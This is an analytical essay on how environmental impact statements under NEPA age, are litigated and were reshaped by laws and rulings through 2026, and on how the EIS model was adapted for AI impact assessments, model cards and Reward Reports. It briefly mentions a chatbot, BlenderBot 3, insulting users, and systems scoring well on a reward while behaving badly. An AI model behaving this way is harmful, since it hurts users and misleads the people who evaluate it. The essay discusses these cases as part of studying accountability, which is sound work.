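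A lawsuit can greatly change a project, as one did with the Century Freeway in Los Angeles. Officials had approved and funded the road several years before NEPA. Environmental and community groups sued soon after the act took effect, and in 1972 a court halted the project after crews had cleared a third of the route. In 1979 the state settled through a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. The decree required the state to build new housing at an expected cost of $300 million, compared with an original budget of $500 million for the entire freeway. The road opened in 1993 and cost about $2.2 billion.

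Bennon and Wilson take this history from the political scientist Robert Kagan, who presents it as a warning. He describes a decade of bitter hearings over a road that hardly anyone, even along the route, opposed building. The lawsuit probably helped people who needed the new homes. But it is weaker evidence that court review improves impact statements, because the housing came from a settlement and the groups had also sued under California's environmental law.

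The threat of a lawsuit can have similar effects. The planners of Boston's Big Dig, which put a downtown highway underground, signed more than 1,500 agreements to reduce or make up for the project's harm, partly to keep opponents from suing. The agreements accounted for half of the project's cost. A count of rulings leaves out both their benefits and their expense. Breakthrough infers from the agencies' high win rate that lawsuits seldom change environmental reviews, but many changes may happen before a judge rules, or before anyone sues.

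### Do agencies avoid reopening a statement?

Very little evidence exists on what a revision costs. Most agencies do not record costs even for original statements. The Department of Energy spent an average of $5.8 million on each statement between 2003 and 2012, and a few cost more than $10 million. The Council on Environmental Quality leaves supplements out of its figures on completion times, partly because some had no notice of intent from which to measure. A 700-page statement probably costs more to revise than a 100-page one, but an agency can also supplement a single chapter.

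Ruple and Race counted 329 final supplements that agencies issued between 2001 and 2013, about one for every nine original statements. From 2019 to 2024, agencies issued final supplements for 106 projects. These totals do not show whether agencies revised too rarely, because they do not include how many other statements had gone out of date.

Agencies have some reason to fear revising an impact statement. Courts ruled on the adequacy of 28.9 percent of the supplements in Ruple and Race's data and, from 2005 to 2013, found 15 percent inadequate, more than twice the rate for original statements. But agencies often write supplements for projects that are already in trouble, so the projects may explain the poor results, rather than the decision to revise.

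Bennon and Wilson found that projects with supplements were more likely to face lawsuits. They doubt that the supplements provoked the lawsuits and think agencies probably wrote more because they expected someone to sue. If so, fear of a lawsuit led agencies to reopen their statements, at least before approving the projects.

Agencies may have less reason to update an impact statement after approval than before it. A new document gives opponents something to challenge, and under *Norton* the duty to supplement may already have ended. Agencies could therefore leave old statements unrevised even if courts had never made them longer.

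The evidence supports the first step of the argument, that agencies can lose cases because of omissions, and the growth in length is well documented. Evidence linking the two comes mostly from practitioners. Their testimony is credible because they are describing their own work, but it cannot show how much of the length came from fear of lawsuits. The last two steps, that long documents are costly to revise and that they are therefore neglected, have hardly been studied, and the work on supplements gives some reason to doubt them.

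## 2023 to December 2026: Congress and the Supreme Court narrow review

For its first 53 years, NEPA itself had no page limits or deadlines. Congress added both in the Fiscal Responsibility Act, which President Joe Biden signed on 3 June 2023 as part of a deal on the federal debt limit. An environmental impact statement was now limited to 150 pages, or 300 if the proposal was extraordinarily complex, and the agency had two years to finish it. For an environmental assessment, the limits were 75 pages and one year.

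These limits left agencies some flexibility. Citations and appendices did not count toward the page limit, so an agency could move a long fish survey into an appendix. It could also extend the deadline after consulting the applicant. If it missed the deadline without extending it, the applicant could ask a court to intervene.

A faster review should leave a statement less out of date when the agency decides. But the two-year deadline ran from the notice of intent at the latest, so an agency worried about missing it had a reason to do its surveys before the two years began, and would then finish on time with older data.

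The 2023 law also gave NEPA its first rule on aging analysis. The rule applied to programmatic reviews, which cover a whole group of projects, such as all the small dams planned for one river basin, but not to the ordinary statement for a single dam. For five years, an agency could rely on a programmatic review when it assessed a particular dam, unless substantial new circumstances or information had emerged about the harm. After five years, it first had to reevaluate the analysis and its assumptions. The Council on Environmental Quality had given similar advice about five-year-old statements in 1981, but the 2023 rule was binding.

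### The end of the national rule on supplements

For ordinary statements, the rule on supplements was still in the Council's regulations, which had a weak legal basis. Congress had never expressly given the Council power to make binding rules. The Council relied on President Carter's 1977 order, and for decades courts applied the regulations without settling whether a president could grant that power.

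In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit considered the question in *Marin Audubon Society v. FAA*, a case about tourist flights over national parks near San Francisco. Two of the three judges concluded that the Council had no such power, although neither side had asked them to decide this. The full court declined to rehear the case, but most of its judges wrote that the panel's conclusion was unnecessary to the result. In February 2025 a federal judge in North Dakota agreed with the panel and struck down the Council's latest revision of its regulations.

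By then President Trump had removed most of the dispute's practical importance. On 20 January 2025 he revoked Carter's order and told the Council to propose withdrawing the regulations, which ceased to apply on 11 April 2025.

The withdrawal removed both triggers for a supplement, which were a substantial change to the project and significant new information. Agencies must still supplement their statements, because the Supreme Court in *Marsh* derived that duty from the purpose of NEPA. But each agency now describes the duty in its own procedures, so opponents can no longer cite one rule that binds every agency. The withdrawal also ended the national rules against late statements, including the one that stopped agencies from limiting their choices before the record of decision.

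### *Seven County* and deference to agencies

In 2021 the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railroads, approved an 88-mile line to connect Utah's oil-producing Uinta Basin to the national rail network. The board's impact statement had more than 3,600 pages. The board studied the effects of building and running the railway in detail, but it studied much less closely the extra drilling the line might encourage and the refining of the oil, much of it on the Gulf Coast. Eagle County in Colorado and several environmental groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit canceled the approval in 2023, partly because of these gaps.

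The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 on 29 May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, held that the board did not have to study the drilling and refining, because these were separate projects that it did not regulate. He also told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on which effects to study and in how much detail, as long as their choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness".

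Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues relied on a narrower reason. They thought the law did not let the board refuse the railway over what other companies did with the oil, so a longer study of those effects could not have informed its decision.

Kavanaugh blamed overly strict judges for slow projects and ever longer analysis, a link that counts of lawsuits had not established. If he was right, statements should now get shorter. Researchers will find this hard to test because the ruling applied to every agency on the same day and the 2023 page limits also encourage shorter statements.

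*Seven County* probably changed less for supplements than for original statements, since judges already deferred to agencies under *Marsh*. It does affect supplements indirectly, because if an agency never studied the drilling, it made no prediction that a later boom could prove wrong.

Kavanaugh also wrote in the opinion that a flawed statement need not lead a court to cancel a project's approval, at least without reason to believe that the agency might reject the project after a fuller analysis. A court could therefore still cancel an approval where the missing facts might have changed the decision, until Congress removed that possibility the following year.

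### How the 2026 act became law

Republican senators Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee and Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 30 September 2026. In November, Capito, Lee and colleagues' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) proposed inserting a revised version into H.R. 2347, a House tax bill about damages for sexual abuse. The Senate passed it on 19 November, according to Johansson's *BAAJA and NEPA* (2026). The House passed it on the night of 1 December, when the White House's *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026) announced that the bill was going to the President. He signed it two days later.

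The speed also drew objections. In *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a letter to House leaders, environmental and energy law scholars Camacho, Glicksman and colleagues (2026) complained that Congress had held no hearing and published no committee report. The public had about two days to read the 494-page substitute before a key Senate vote on 9 November. The bill was 614 pages long by the time the House took it up.

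Joule Post's account of 5 December, after the signing, lists the main changes to lawsuits as a 150-day limit, a requirement that plaintiffs have commented first, and remand as the only remedy. Bookbinder's two memos against the bill give more detail, but the first describes the September version and the second the November substitute. The text kept changing, so the final wording may differ on some points.

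### Fewer reviews, and faster ones

The act reduces the number of projects that need a statement. The September bill added exclusions to the definition of a major federal action, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), a section-by-section summary. The bill let an agency combine two or more categorical exclusions to cover one project, and skip its own review if an equivalent state, tribal or other federal review existed. It also added exclusions for certain gas pipeline work, geothermal tests and infrastructure repairs costing less than $10 million. Johansson warns that these exclusions come with conditions, so not every pipeline or cheap repair is exempt from review.

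The September bill would penalize officials for missing a deadline. Senior career staff responsible for a late review would have to spend at least half their working week on fixing the problem. The head of the agency could not travel more than 25 miles on official business until the review and the project's permits were finished. The November changes kept this travel limit and extended it to the head of the Army Corps of Engineers, according to ENR and EPW Democrats' *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment*.

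Officials would therefore face personal consequences for being late but not for leaving something out. That could end the padding that critics of long statements complain about, but it could just as easily discourage a supervisor from giving a biologist another month to count fish.

### New limits on lawsuits

Section 1110 replaces the general rules for suing over a NEPA review. Bookbinder compared the September version with the law as it stood:

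| | Earlier law | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue | Usually six years | 150 days |
| Issues a plaintiff may raise | Any issue that somebody raised in comments | Only issues the plaintiff raised in comments |
| Harm a plaintiff must show | Actual or imminent injury | Actual or imminent injury amounting to "direct harm" |
| First court | Usually a trial court | A federal appeals court |
| Remedy for a flawed review | Remand, vacatur or an injunction | Remand, with the approval still in effect |

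The section also writes the deference from *Seven County* into the statute, so a future Supreme Court could not remove it just by overruling that decision. The Democrats' summary mentions only two changes made to this section in November. One sends certain cases, including those about gas and electricity projects, to the D.C. Circuit. The other exempts projects whose comment periods came before the act from the new requirement to comment.

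Bookbinder concedes that people who followed the review can easily decide within the 150-day limit whether to sue, and that they now need to file only a one-page petition at first. Highway projects had already operated under a 150-day limit for more than a decade.

He objects more strongly to the comment rule. Suppose a town warns that a dam could flood its hospital, and a fishing group comments only on salmon. If the agency answers the town badly and the town does not sue, the fishing group cannot raise the flood risk in court, even though the agency had a chance to respond to it. Supporters can answer that the rule rewards people who speak up early, as the Supreme Court had wanted since *Vermont Yankee*.

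Both limits work better for lawsuits over new statements than for claims that old ones need updating. Commenters cannot raise facts that nobody knows yet. The groups that challenged Elk Creek Dam sued more than three years after its approval, over evidence from the year they sued. Unless courts restart the 150 days when new evidence appears, a case like theirs would fail before a judge considered the evidence about fish.

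The change in remedy goes further than the others. Under *Seven County*, a judge could still cancel an approval if better information might have led the agency to deny it, but the act forbids this however serious the omission. IFP criticized the same feature in the SPEED Act, an earlier bill that the House passed in December 2025, because a flat ban on vacatur treats a small technical error and a complete failure of analysis alike. The SPEED Act would at least have required courts to have the agency correct its error within 180 days.

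Bookbinder imagines a two-page statement claiming that a coal plant in a poor neighborhood would do no significant harm. He thinks opponents would hardly bother to sue, because a court could only ask for a longer statement while the plant went ahead. The example is extreme, but he is right that NEPA no longer offers a way to stop the plant. The plant would still need permits under pollution laws, and a court can still halt a project for breaking another statute, though plaintiffs seeking an early order now have to show a "substantial likelihood" of winning. Sankar (2026), in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, a commentary for the environmental law group Earthjustice, predicted that NEPA would become "virtually impossible to enforce".

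### Research that appears after the review begins

In October, Earthjustice's *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) warned that the bill would "freeze federal analysis in time". The guide predates the November substitute, but Bookbinder reports that the substitute did not change the relevant provision, which excuses agencies from considering "any scientific or technical research that becomes publicly available" after they publish a notice of intent or a decision to prepare an environmental document.

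Under the 2023 law, an agency deciding what level of review a project needed did not have to carry out new research unless the research was essential and reasonably affordable. The 2026 provision goes further and lets agencies disregard evidence that somebody else has produced and paid for, even if it arrives before the comment deadline.

"Freeze" is still slightly too strong, because the provision permits agencies to disregard new research but does not require them to. An agency can still read a new salmon study and change the dam's design, but it will be tempted not to if it has only six weeks left before its deadline.

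The longer a review takes, the more evidence this affects. At the 2024 median of 2.2 years, a salmon study could be two years old and still fall outside the review. If agencies meet the two-year deadline, the gap shrinks. Supporters can fairly argue that a fast review with a fixed cutoff may rest on newer science than a six-year review without one.

A fixed cutoff also keeps opponents from timing a new study to arrive just before a decision. But the significance test in *Marsh* already guarded against endless updates, and the 2026 provision has no exception for significant research, even for a discovery that would clearly have changed the agency's decision.

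The effect on supplements is less certain. Neither Bookbinder's memos nor the Democrats' list of changes mentions a new rule on when an agency must supplement a finished statement. That leaves the duty from *Marsh* in place alongside a provision that seems to contradict part of it, and judges could reconcile the two in different ways.

They could read the provision literally. Research published five years after the notice is still published "after" it, so no such study could require an agency to write a supplement. Or they could read the provision as setting a cutoff only for preparing the document, so that a later federal decision still needs up-to-date information. The second reading fits the purpose of the cutoff better, because an agency that has finished the document no longer needs protection from last-minute studies, but the first is closer to the wording.

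Even the literal reading has limits, because raising the dam by thirty feet is a change to the project, not research. A drought or a new town downstream is not research either, although the agency may need a study to learn how the drought affects the salmon. Opponents will therefore have a better case for a supplement if the developer changes the project than if scientists revise their conclusions.

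### Permits that agencies cannot easily reopen

Until 2026, NEPA had no rule on whether an agency could alter or revoke a finished statement or the permit that relied on it, as the Congressional Research Service noted in its analysis of the SPEED Act. The House committee that considered the bill wanted to protect the documents, and its report contains a draft rule that an agency may not "rescind, withdraw, amend, alter, or otherwise render ineffective" certain completed environmental documents.

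Section 1401 of the 2026 act, as Bookbinder quotes it from the substitute, instead bars agencies from revoking, suspending, reopening or materially changing a federal permit in effect on or after 6 November 2026, except in listed circumstances. It covers projects with sponsors outside the federal government, so it would protect a permit for a company's dam but not for one built by the Army Corps of Engineers.

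The November changes softened this rule. An agency may now also act because of harm to human health or the environment. The changes also removed "clear and convincing evidence" from the standard of review, and a developer must now prove bad faith to collect additional damages. Earlier descriptions of the bill as locking in permits whatever happens are therefore out of date, although Bookbinder thought the substitute made this part of the bill worse overall. He expects agencies to avoid the exceptions because they could owe very large sums if a court disagreed.

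The environmental exception determines how much follow-up can achieve. If the camera on a fish ladder shows that the salmon run has collapsed, an agency can act only if the collapse fits the exception and officials are willing to defend that view in court. Under a narrow exception, the count would do little more than record the damage. If a federal permit already requires more water when fish numbers fall below a set level, the agency may not need to reopen anything, because it would only be enforcing the permit. Agencies therefore have a new reason to write such triggers into permits at the start.

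### The case for certainty

ClearPath Action, a conservative clean-energy group that supported the act, promised in its summary, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)* (2026), that the bill would keep the standards of review, set firm deadlines and stop years of lawsuits from killing projects that agencies had already approved.

The argument about lawsuits is that NEPA requires only a procedure, so an agency that loses in court can correct its statement and approve the same dam again, and opponents can then sue over the correction. IFP calls this cycle of review, lawsuit, vacatur and new review a "doom loop". If the agency was always going to approve the dam, the cycle delays it by years without saving any fish. Investors may also abandon a good project because they cannot tell when the cycle will end, and this applies to solar farms as much as to pipelines.

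The argument about permits is stronger than its critics usually admit. In August 2025 the Interior Department ordered the developer of Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm near Rhode Island, to stop work. The project had its permits and was about 80 percent complete. A federal judge let construction resume a month later. For such projects, the November substitute included a rule that once a court has blocked an agency's action against a project, the agency must get a court order before taking another.

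An agency that can revise an approval when the facts change can also revise it when a new president takes office, and a company cannot easily insure itself against that political risk. The two Democratic sponsors had reason to care about this risk, because Portuondo (2026), in *Trump signs permitting bill into law*, reports that Whitehouse wanted the act to produce more renewable energy, which Trump has been reluctant to support.

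None of this required Congress to remove vacatur in every case. A law could let courts cancel an approval only when the omitted facts might have changed the decision, which is close to what *Seven County* already allowed. Supporters of removing vacatur reply that a company could not predict how a judge would apply such a test, and investors want to know before they build. Whether that extra certainty is worth it depends on how many bad projects vacatur used to stop, and nobody has a good count.

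Camacho and colleagues add that reviews had already sped up before the act. That finding weakens the case for further deadlines but does not address the complaint about what happens after a review ends.

### A data center approved with a solar facility's review

A dispute in Nevada shows the risk of reusing an old environmental review. An agency approved a data center there based on a review written for a solar facility. A stay suspended the approval in September 2026, but it is temporary and does not settle whether the review was good enough.

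Reusing a review is often sensible. If a second project would stand on the same land, the survey of rare plants and archaeological remains may still be valid, and repeating it would waste money. But the old review may not cover effects that come from the new project rather than the site. A data center uses large amounts of electricity, may also need water for cooling and generators for power cuts, and can run fans all night. A review of a solar facility, which supplies electricity, would have had no reason to cover these effects.

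The November substitute confirmed that agencies may use analysis prepared for "a different but similar project". A data center may cover about as much ground as a solar facility but has a very different demand for power, so the sensible test compares the projects one effect at a time. The phrase does not clearly require that, and after *Seven County* a judge would give considerable weight to the agency's own view of what counts as similar.

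Under the new remedy, a court that found the borrowed review inadequate could send it back to the agency but could not suspend the approval on that ground. The company could build while the agency studied the data center's water use for the first time.

### Correcting the statement while the project goes ahead

Suppose a company receives a federal permit for a dam on 1 March 2027. A fishing group that commented on the salmon has until 29 July to sue. The group sues, and in late 2028 an appeals court finds that the agency ignored an important study, published before the notice of intent, showing that fish ladders of this type work badly. The court remands the statement to the agency, but the permit stays in effect and construction continues.

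A year later, when the reservoir is already filling, the agency publishes a corrected statement, which predicts that the dam will cut the salmon run by 60 percent instead of 10. The agency could try to use the exception for environmental harm to demand a better fish ladder or larger releases of water, but it could no longer choose a smaller dam or another site.

The lawsuit's correction would make the statement accurate only late, but it would still have some value. People downstream would know what to expect, state officials might use the figures in their own decisions, and the agency could make a better forecast for its next dam.

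Agencies can still do more than the act requires. They have to revise their NEPA procedures by 1 June 2027, and the research provision does not stop them from promising to consider important new studies until the day they decide. They could also restore the old triggers for supplements, or require a fresh look at any borrowed review when the new project would use more water or power than the old one. An agency that adopts such rules will take on work that its competitors for staff and funding avoid, and its officials will still have to consider the travel ban.

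## 2018 to 2023: the impact statement is adapted for AI

By 2018 American public agencies were using software to score teachers, assign children to schools and estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. Few agencies had to tell the public. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that agencies assess such systems before adopting them, and used NEPA as one of their models. They wrote it for the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the social effects of AI. They credited the environmental impact statement with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values and informing the public about complicated science, though they did not think it had solved environmental problems.

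### AI Now's proposal, step by step

Suppose a city housing office wants software that ranks applicants for subsidized apartments. Under AI Now's plan, it would do the following:

1. Before signing a contract, the office publishes its definition of an "automated decision system". A very broad definition would cover a spell-checker, and a very narrow one might leave out the ranking software.
2. It tells the public what the software is for, whom it will affect, how staff will use it and when.
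3. It assesses how the software might harm different groups and explains how it would prevent or correct the harm.
4. It publishes a plan for letting outside researchers examine the software soon after it goes into use, for example within six months.
5. The public comments on all of this.
6. Anyone who thinks the office hid a system or assessed it badly can complain to an oversight body or, if the office refuses to correct the problem, go to court.
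7. The office renews the assessment on a fixed schedule, for example every two years, with a new round of comments and challenges.

The plan would cover software however an agency obtained it. The data company Palantir had given its software to the New Orleans police for free, which made the agreement harder for the city council to notice. The mayor's office let it expire after a journalist exposed it.

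The EIS procedure has counterparts to early assessment, public notice, comment and challenge, but not to renewal or access for researchers, because an ordinary EIS has no expiry date and NEPA does not require anyone to check its predictions. Renewal would also avoid the problem in *Norton*, where the duty to supplement ended because the agency had no decision left to make. The housing office would face new comments every two years even if it wanted to keep the software unchanged.

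AI Now also wanted the public to be able to stop an agency from using a harmful system. NEPA has never given the public a comparable power, because an agency may build a harmful dam if it properly describes the harm.

The plan also had weaknesses. The office could renew its assessment with minimal changes if neither the software nor its setting had changed significantly, and the office itself would be the first to judge whether they had, as the Army Corps of Engineers was at Elk Creek Dam. No rule would require the office to renew early if the vendor retrained the ranking model after three months. Reisman and colleagues worried that researchers and affected communities might test government software without pay, and suggested public funding for the work.

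Later versions kept less of the EIS. *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) compares plans like AI Now's with rules already in force in Europe and Canada. The European Union's data protection law requires organizations to assess risky uses of personal data in similar depth, but they do not have to publish even a summary. Canada replaced long written explanations with about 60 questions, most of them multiple choice, and publishes the answers. The answers are scored, and the total score places a system in one of four risk levels. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes the Canadian version as a checklist. Neither Canada nor the European Union adopted AI Now's comment period or its plan for outside researchers.

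Companies sometimes assess their products voluntarily, but they may do it late. Facebook commissioned a study of its effect on human rights in Myanmar only after people there, including the military, had used the platform to incite genocide. Selbst considers the study a failure that did more for Facebook's image than for human rights.

### The model card records one version at one time

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should attach a model card, a record of one or two pages that is much shorter than an impact assessment. Developers had often learned of a model's errors only after release, from the people those errors had harmed, and the card was meant to prevent this. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face.

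The main example in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" is a card for a model that decides whether a person in a photo is smiling. The card lists the model as version 1, built in 2018 by researchers at Google and the University of Toronto. Suitable uses include finding smiling photos in a collection and describing pictures to blind people. The model is not suitable for detecting emotions, because the people who labeled the photos judged how a face looked, not what the person felt.

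The card breaks down the model's errors by age and gender. When the model labeled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups (a higher false discovery rate). It also missed a larger share of real smiles among men than among women. Mitchell and colleagues could not report errors by race or skin type because the test photos, all of celebrities, had no labels for either.

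These figures apply to one version of the model, tested on one set of photos with one setting. The researchers reported every error rate at a threshold of 0.5, the score above which a photo counts as a smile. A camera app that used the same model with a threshold of 0.8 would produce fewer false positives and miss more real smiles, so the card's error rates would be wrong for that app from the start. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that more training on pictures of older men might balance the errors, but that training would also make the card out of date.

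Mitchell and colleagues expected models to change. Their second card covers a model from Jigsaw, a Google unit, that estimates how likely people are to find an online comment toxic. The first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", as some users had already noticed. By version 5, Jigsaw had made the results much more even. Mitchell and colleagues printed the results for both versions and advised developers to update the card with each new release.

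The original model card proposal included a rule for updates, so the format is not to blame for every card that is out of date. But the rule applies only if the developer treats a change as a release. It would not cover a camera app that changes its threshold, because the model is still version 1. Mitchell and colleagues also admitted that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and they recommended outside audits and better ways for users to report problems.

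### Can a company assess its own system?

AI Now wrote its plan for public agencies, but private companies build most of the software. Selbst considered what would happen if a law required these companies to do the assessments. He thinks such a law would aim to make developers consider possible harms while they can still change the design cheaply, and to make them leave a record that officials and the public can use later.

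Only the developers know enough to do this work, so the law would depend on their cooperation. Selbst expects early assessment to improve designs only at companies that feel a social obligation. Others, concerned about profits and lawsuits, would do only what the law required. He still sees value in the record, because lawmakers cannot write good rules for hiring software or medical AI without knowing which design choices cause which harms.

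If Selbst is right, even an outdated assessment has some use. The housing office's 2018 assessment may describe software the vendor has since replaced, but a legislator could still learn from it that nobody had tested the ranking on disabled applicants. An EIS can also be useful after the dam is built, if officials planning the next dam read it alongside the fish counts.

However, the record must be reasonably honest. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, point out that a company can be liable for ignoring a danger it knew about, so it has a reason not to look for one. This threatens documentation, the part of an assessment law that Selbst has most confidence in. He argues that records can help even when companies comply only in part, and that the industry may come to accept documentation as normal. That may happen, but Selbst relied on research about how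 companies respond to regulation in general, and could not yet study companies under a law of this kind.

### Measured impacts and actual harms

An honest and current assessment can still measure the wrong thing. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) examines how assessors in other fields turn harms into measurable "impacts". Environmental assessors, for example, may estimate how much pollution a project would add to a river, while people experience the harm as illness, inedible crops or the loss of a clean place to swim. Assessors use the pollution figure to represent these harms because experts can measure it, but it may represent them badly.

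The housing office might check every month whether its software makes mistakes equally often for Black and white applicants. The results could look good even as families in shelters waited longer for a home. If nobody measured waiting times, repeating the test would keep the assessment current without revealing the longer waits.

Moss, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Assembling Accountability, from the Ground Up*, think letting companies choose the metrics would be worse than letting them do the measuring. They want auditors, social scientists and people from affected communities to help decide what to measure. Scoping gives the public a similar role in an EIS.

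Some evidence suggests that the form itself influences which harms people notice. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) divided 38 university students into small teams and gave each team one of two imaginary products, either a realistic video chatbot for general use or the same technology used to interview job applicants. Each team filled in an assessment form from the Canadian government, a council of US federal technology officials or Microsoft.

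Afterwards, half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent for their product. Five students added stereotyping to their top concerns, and all five had used Microsoft's form. Only the American form had a question about children, and several students who used it then worried about how the chatbot would affect children. The students' average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale.

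The change in concern is weak evidence, since any discussion of risks might have made students more worried. The stronger evidence is that students with different forms noticed different harms. But the exercise lasted 80 minutes, the products did not exist, and no student risked a job or a bonus by raising a problem. Employees might notice the same harms and decide not to write them down.

### Harms that nobody foresees

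Christian Sandvig, who studies how to audit algorithms for discrimination, raised a more basic doubt before an ethics committee of the Canadian House of Commons. He divided the harms of AI into those people can foresee and those they cannot, and said, "I'm afraid that the second group is quite large," according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Many scandals involved results that nobody had wanted. He accepted that an assessment might have led some developers to build a different system, but doubted that they could have foreseen all of these results.

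The audits of environmental predictions are more encouraging, since they found few effects that nobody had predicted. But the effects of roads and canals are more familiar than those of new software, which may be unlike anything people have used before.

Some surprises, however, occur because nobody tested for the problem. Users discovered that Jigsaw's first model handled comments about gay people badly, which a simple test before release could have revealed. Mitchell and colleagues ran such a test with an existing public test set that puts different identity terms into the same template sentences. They thought routine model cards might help developers find this kind of bias earlier.

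A better example for Sandvig would be a harm that depends on how people respond to a system. Suppose applicants learn that the housing software favors those who have moved often, and some start moving more often to raise their rank. A test on old applications could not detect this, because those applicants had never heard of the software. The office would have to watch what people did after it began using the ranking. AI Now's plan for outside researchers would help, but a longer assessment before the purchase probably would not.

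### Dynamic documentation

Two years after Selbst's article, Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) used the history of the EIS in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* to argue that developers should update AI documents continuously. They argued that AI documents had inherited the limits of environmental statements without their strengths.

Their account of the EIS draws on Friesema and Culhane's 1976 article. Officials made decisions in small steps and could not consider a project's effects as a whole, so the statements became justifications instead of a way to hold agencies to their predictions. Agencies also confused social effects with economic ones and gave the work to people with too little training.

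Mehta and colleagues count public comment among the strengths of environmental impact statements, because it opened agencies' decisions to outsiders. In a 1977 statement on storing oil in a Texas salt dome, the comments and replies took up fifteen pages. By 2020, one project had drawn about 59,000 comments. Mehta and colleagues ask why AI systems, which may affect far more people, do not face similar scrutiny.

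They think model cards are too narrow for complex products. Their example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. It combined several models, including one that judged whether a user was trying to provoke it into bad behavior. That model depended on user feedback, earlier evaluations by paid testers and other safety models. A reader could study an accurate card for every model and still not know why the chatbot insulted someone.

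In their view, the Canadian assessment has the opposite fault. It covers the effects of a system but includes little about the design choices behind them. They examined a completed form for a tool that reads employee reviews. It began with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes of the decision were very high, and gave no room to explain the answers. It identified only the general type of training data. They suspect such a form could serve mainly as a rubber stamp.

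China requires companies to file short written answers about certain algorithms, including their risks and how the company prevents them, but companies can keep these answers vague. Mehta and colleagues cite two scholars at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who read part of the filing for the list of popular searches on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The scholars found it so general that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed the contents.

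These criticisms are persuasive, but they are more about missing information than outdated information. Continuous updates would help only if the documents also contained the right information. Meta could update its cards daily without explaining how the models worked together, and Weibo could refile the same vague answers every week.

### Reward Reports and the changelog

Mehta and colleagues base their proposal on an earlier paper, with which it shares an author. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed a document that developers would keep revising while a system was in use. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and learns to prefer those that earn a high score, called a reward. So a news feed rewarded for likes will promote different posts from one rewarded for long comments.

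Gilbert and colleagues apply this idea to any system that developers retrain or adjust in response to use. A Reward Report has six sections:

- System details, such as who runs the system and from what date.
- The goal, how the developers measure success, and known ways in which the system could score well while behaving badly.
- The people and institutions the system affects, and how they can contest its decisions.
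- The technical design, including where the data comes from and how often the developers retrain the system.
- Test results, and how well they predict behavior in real use.
- Maintenance, with a schedule for reviewing the report, a list of events that require an earlier review, and a changelog.

In the changelog, the developers record each update, the reason for it and what they learned since the previous report. The housing office might write that appeals by single parents had risen from 3 to 9 percent in February, and that the vendor had found an error in how the model counted household income and had retrained the model on 4 March. A new model card would give the error rates after 4 March, while the changelog would also record the mistaken assumption and the evidence that revealed it.

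Gilbert and colleagues give other reasons why a series of model cards would not be enough. Cards do not record why developers chose a learning method, or what evidence would persuade them that they had chosen badly. A company can also replace a model without changing the website or programming interface people use to access it, so users may not realize they need a new card.

The early reviews work like the salmon threshold in the dam example. A Reward Report might require a review if more than 5 percent of applicants won their appeals in any month. But the dam's trigger required the agency to change how it ran the dam, while a Reward Report's trigger may require the developer only to revisit a document.

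A sample report prepared with BlenderBot 3's designers covered questions such as how often Meta would retrain the language model, which outputs would make the designers take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its public use. This example shows that developers can fill in the form for a real product. It doesn't show whether they would keep updating it for years or build a safer system because of it.

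Mehta and colleagues think Reward Reports still fall short because they do not track a system's performance on fixed measures over time. They propose to collect users' feedback continuously, treat it somewhat like public comments on an EIS, and sort it using standard measures. They suggest the seven used in HELM, a set of tests for language models, which include accuracy, fairness and toxicity. Developers would then use the results to update the report regularly.

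Mehta and colleagues draw a comparison with the Hazard Ranking System, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses to score polluted sites so that officials can compare very different sites on one scale. A site with a high enough score also becomes eligible for long-term action by the EPA. Mehta and colleagues do not propose a similar consequence for an AI system with bad results.

Standard measures would make it easier to compare systems and notice a decline. They could also widen the gap that Metcalf and colleagues warn about, because a complaint that fits none of the seven categories might be left out of the totals. For example, a family's long wait for an apartment is not a problem of toxicity or accuracy, so the office would need to keep the original complaints as well as the scores.

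### Does the history of the EIS support continuous records?

*Dynamic Documentation* covers the history of the EIS in only a few pages, and its main source for that history appeared two years before the 1978 regulations. Mehta and colleagues conclude from that source that officials made decisions piecemeal and the statements came to justify them. More frequent updates would not have made those officials consider a project as a whole. Similarly, if the housing office has already signed a ten-year contract, even a perfect changelog may end up justifying that decision in detail.

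Mehta and colleagues do not use the better evidence for keeping continuous records. The audits and the study for NEPA's 25th anniversary documented failures of follow-up, a problem that continuous records could address.

Mehta and colleagues also leave out supplements, although the EIS had a rule for updates from 1978. Agencies decided for themselves what was significant, and courts usually accepted their decisions. A developer who controls the triggers in a Reward Report could likewise avoid a review by deciding that a rise in appeals was not significant.

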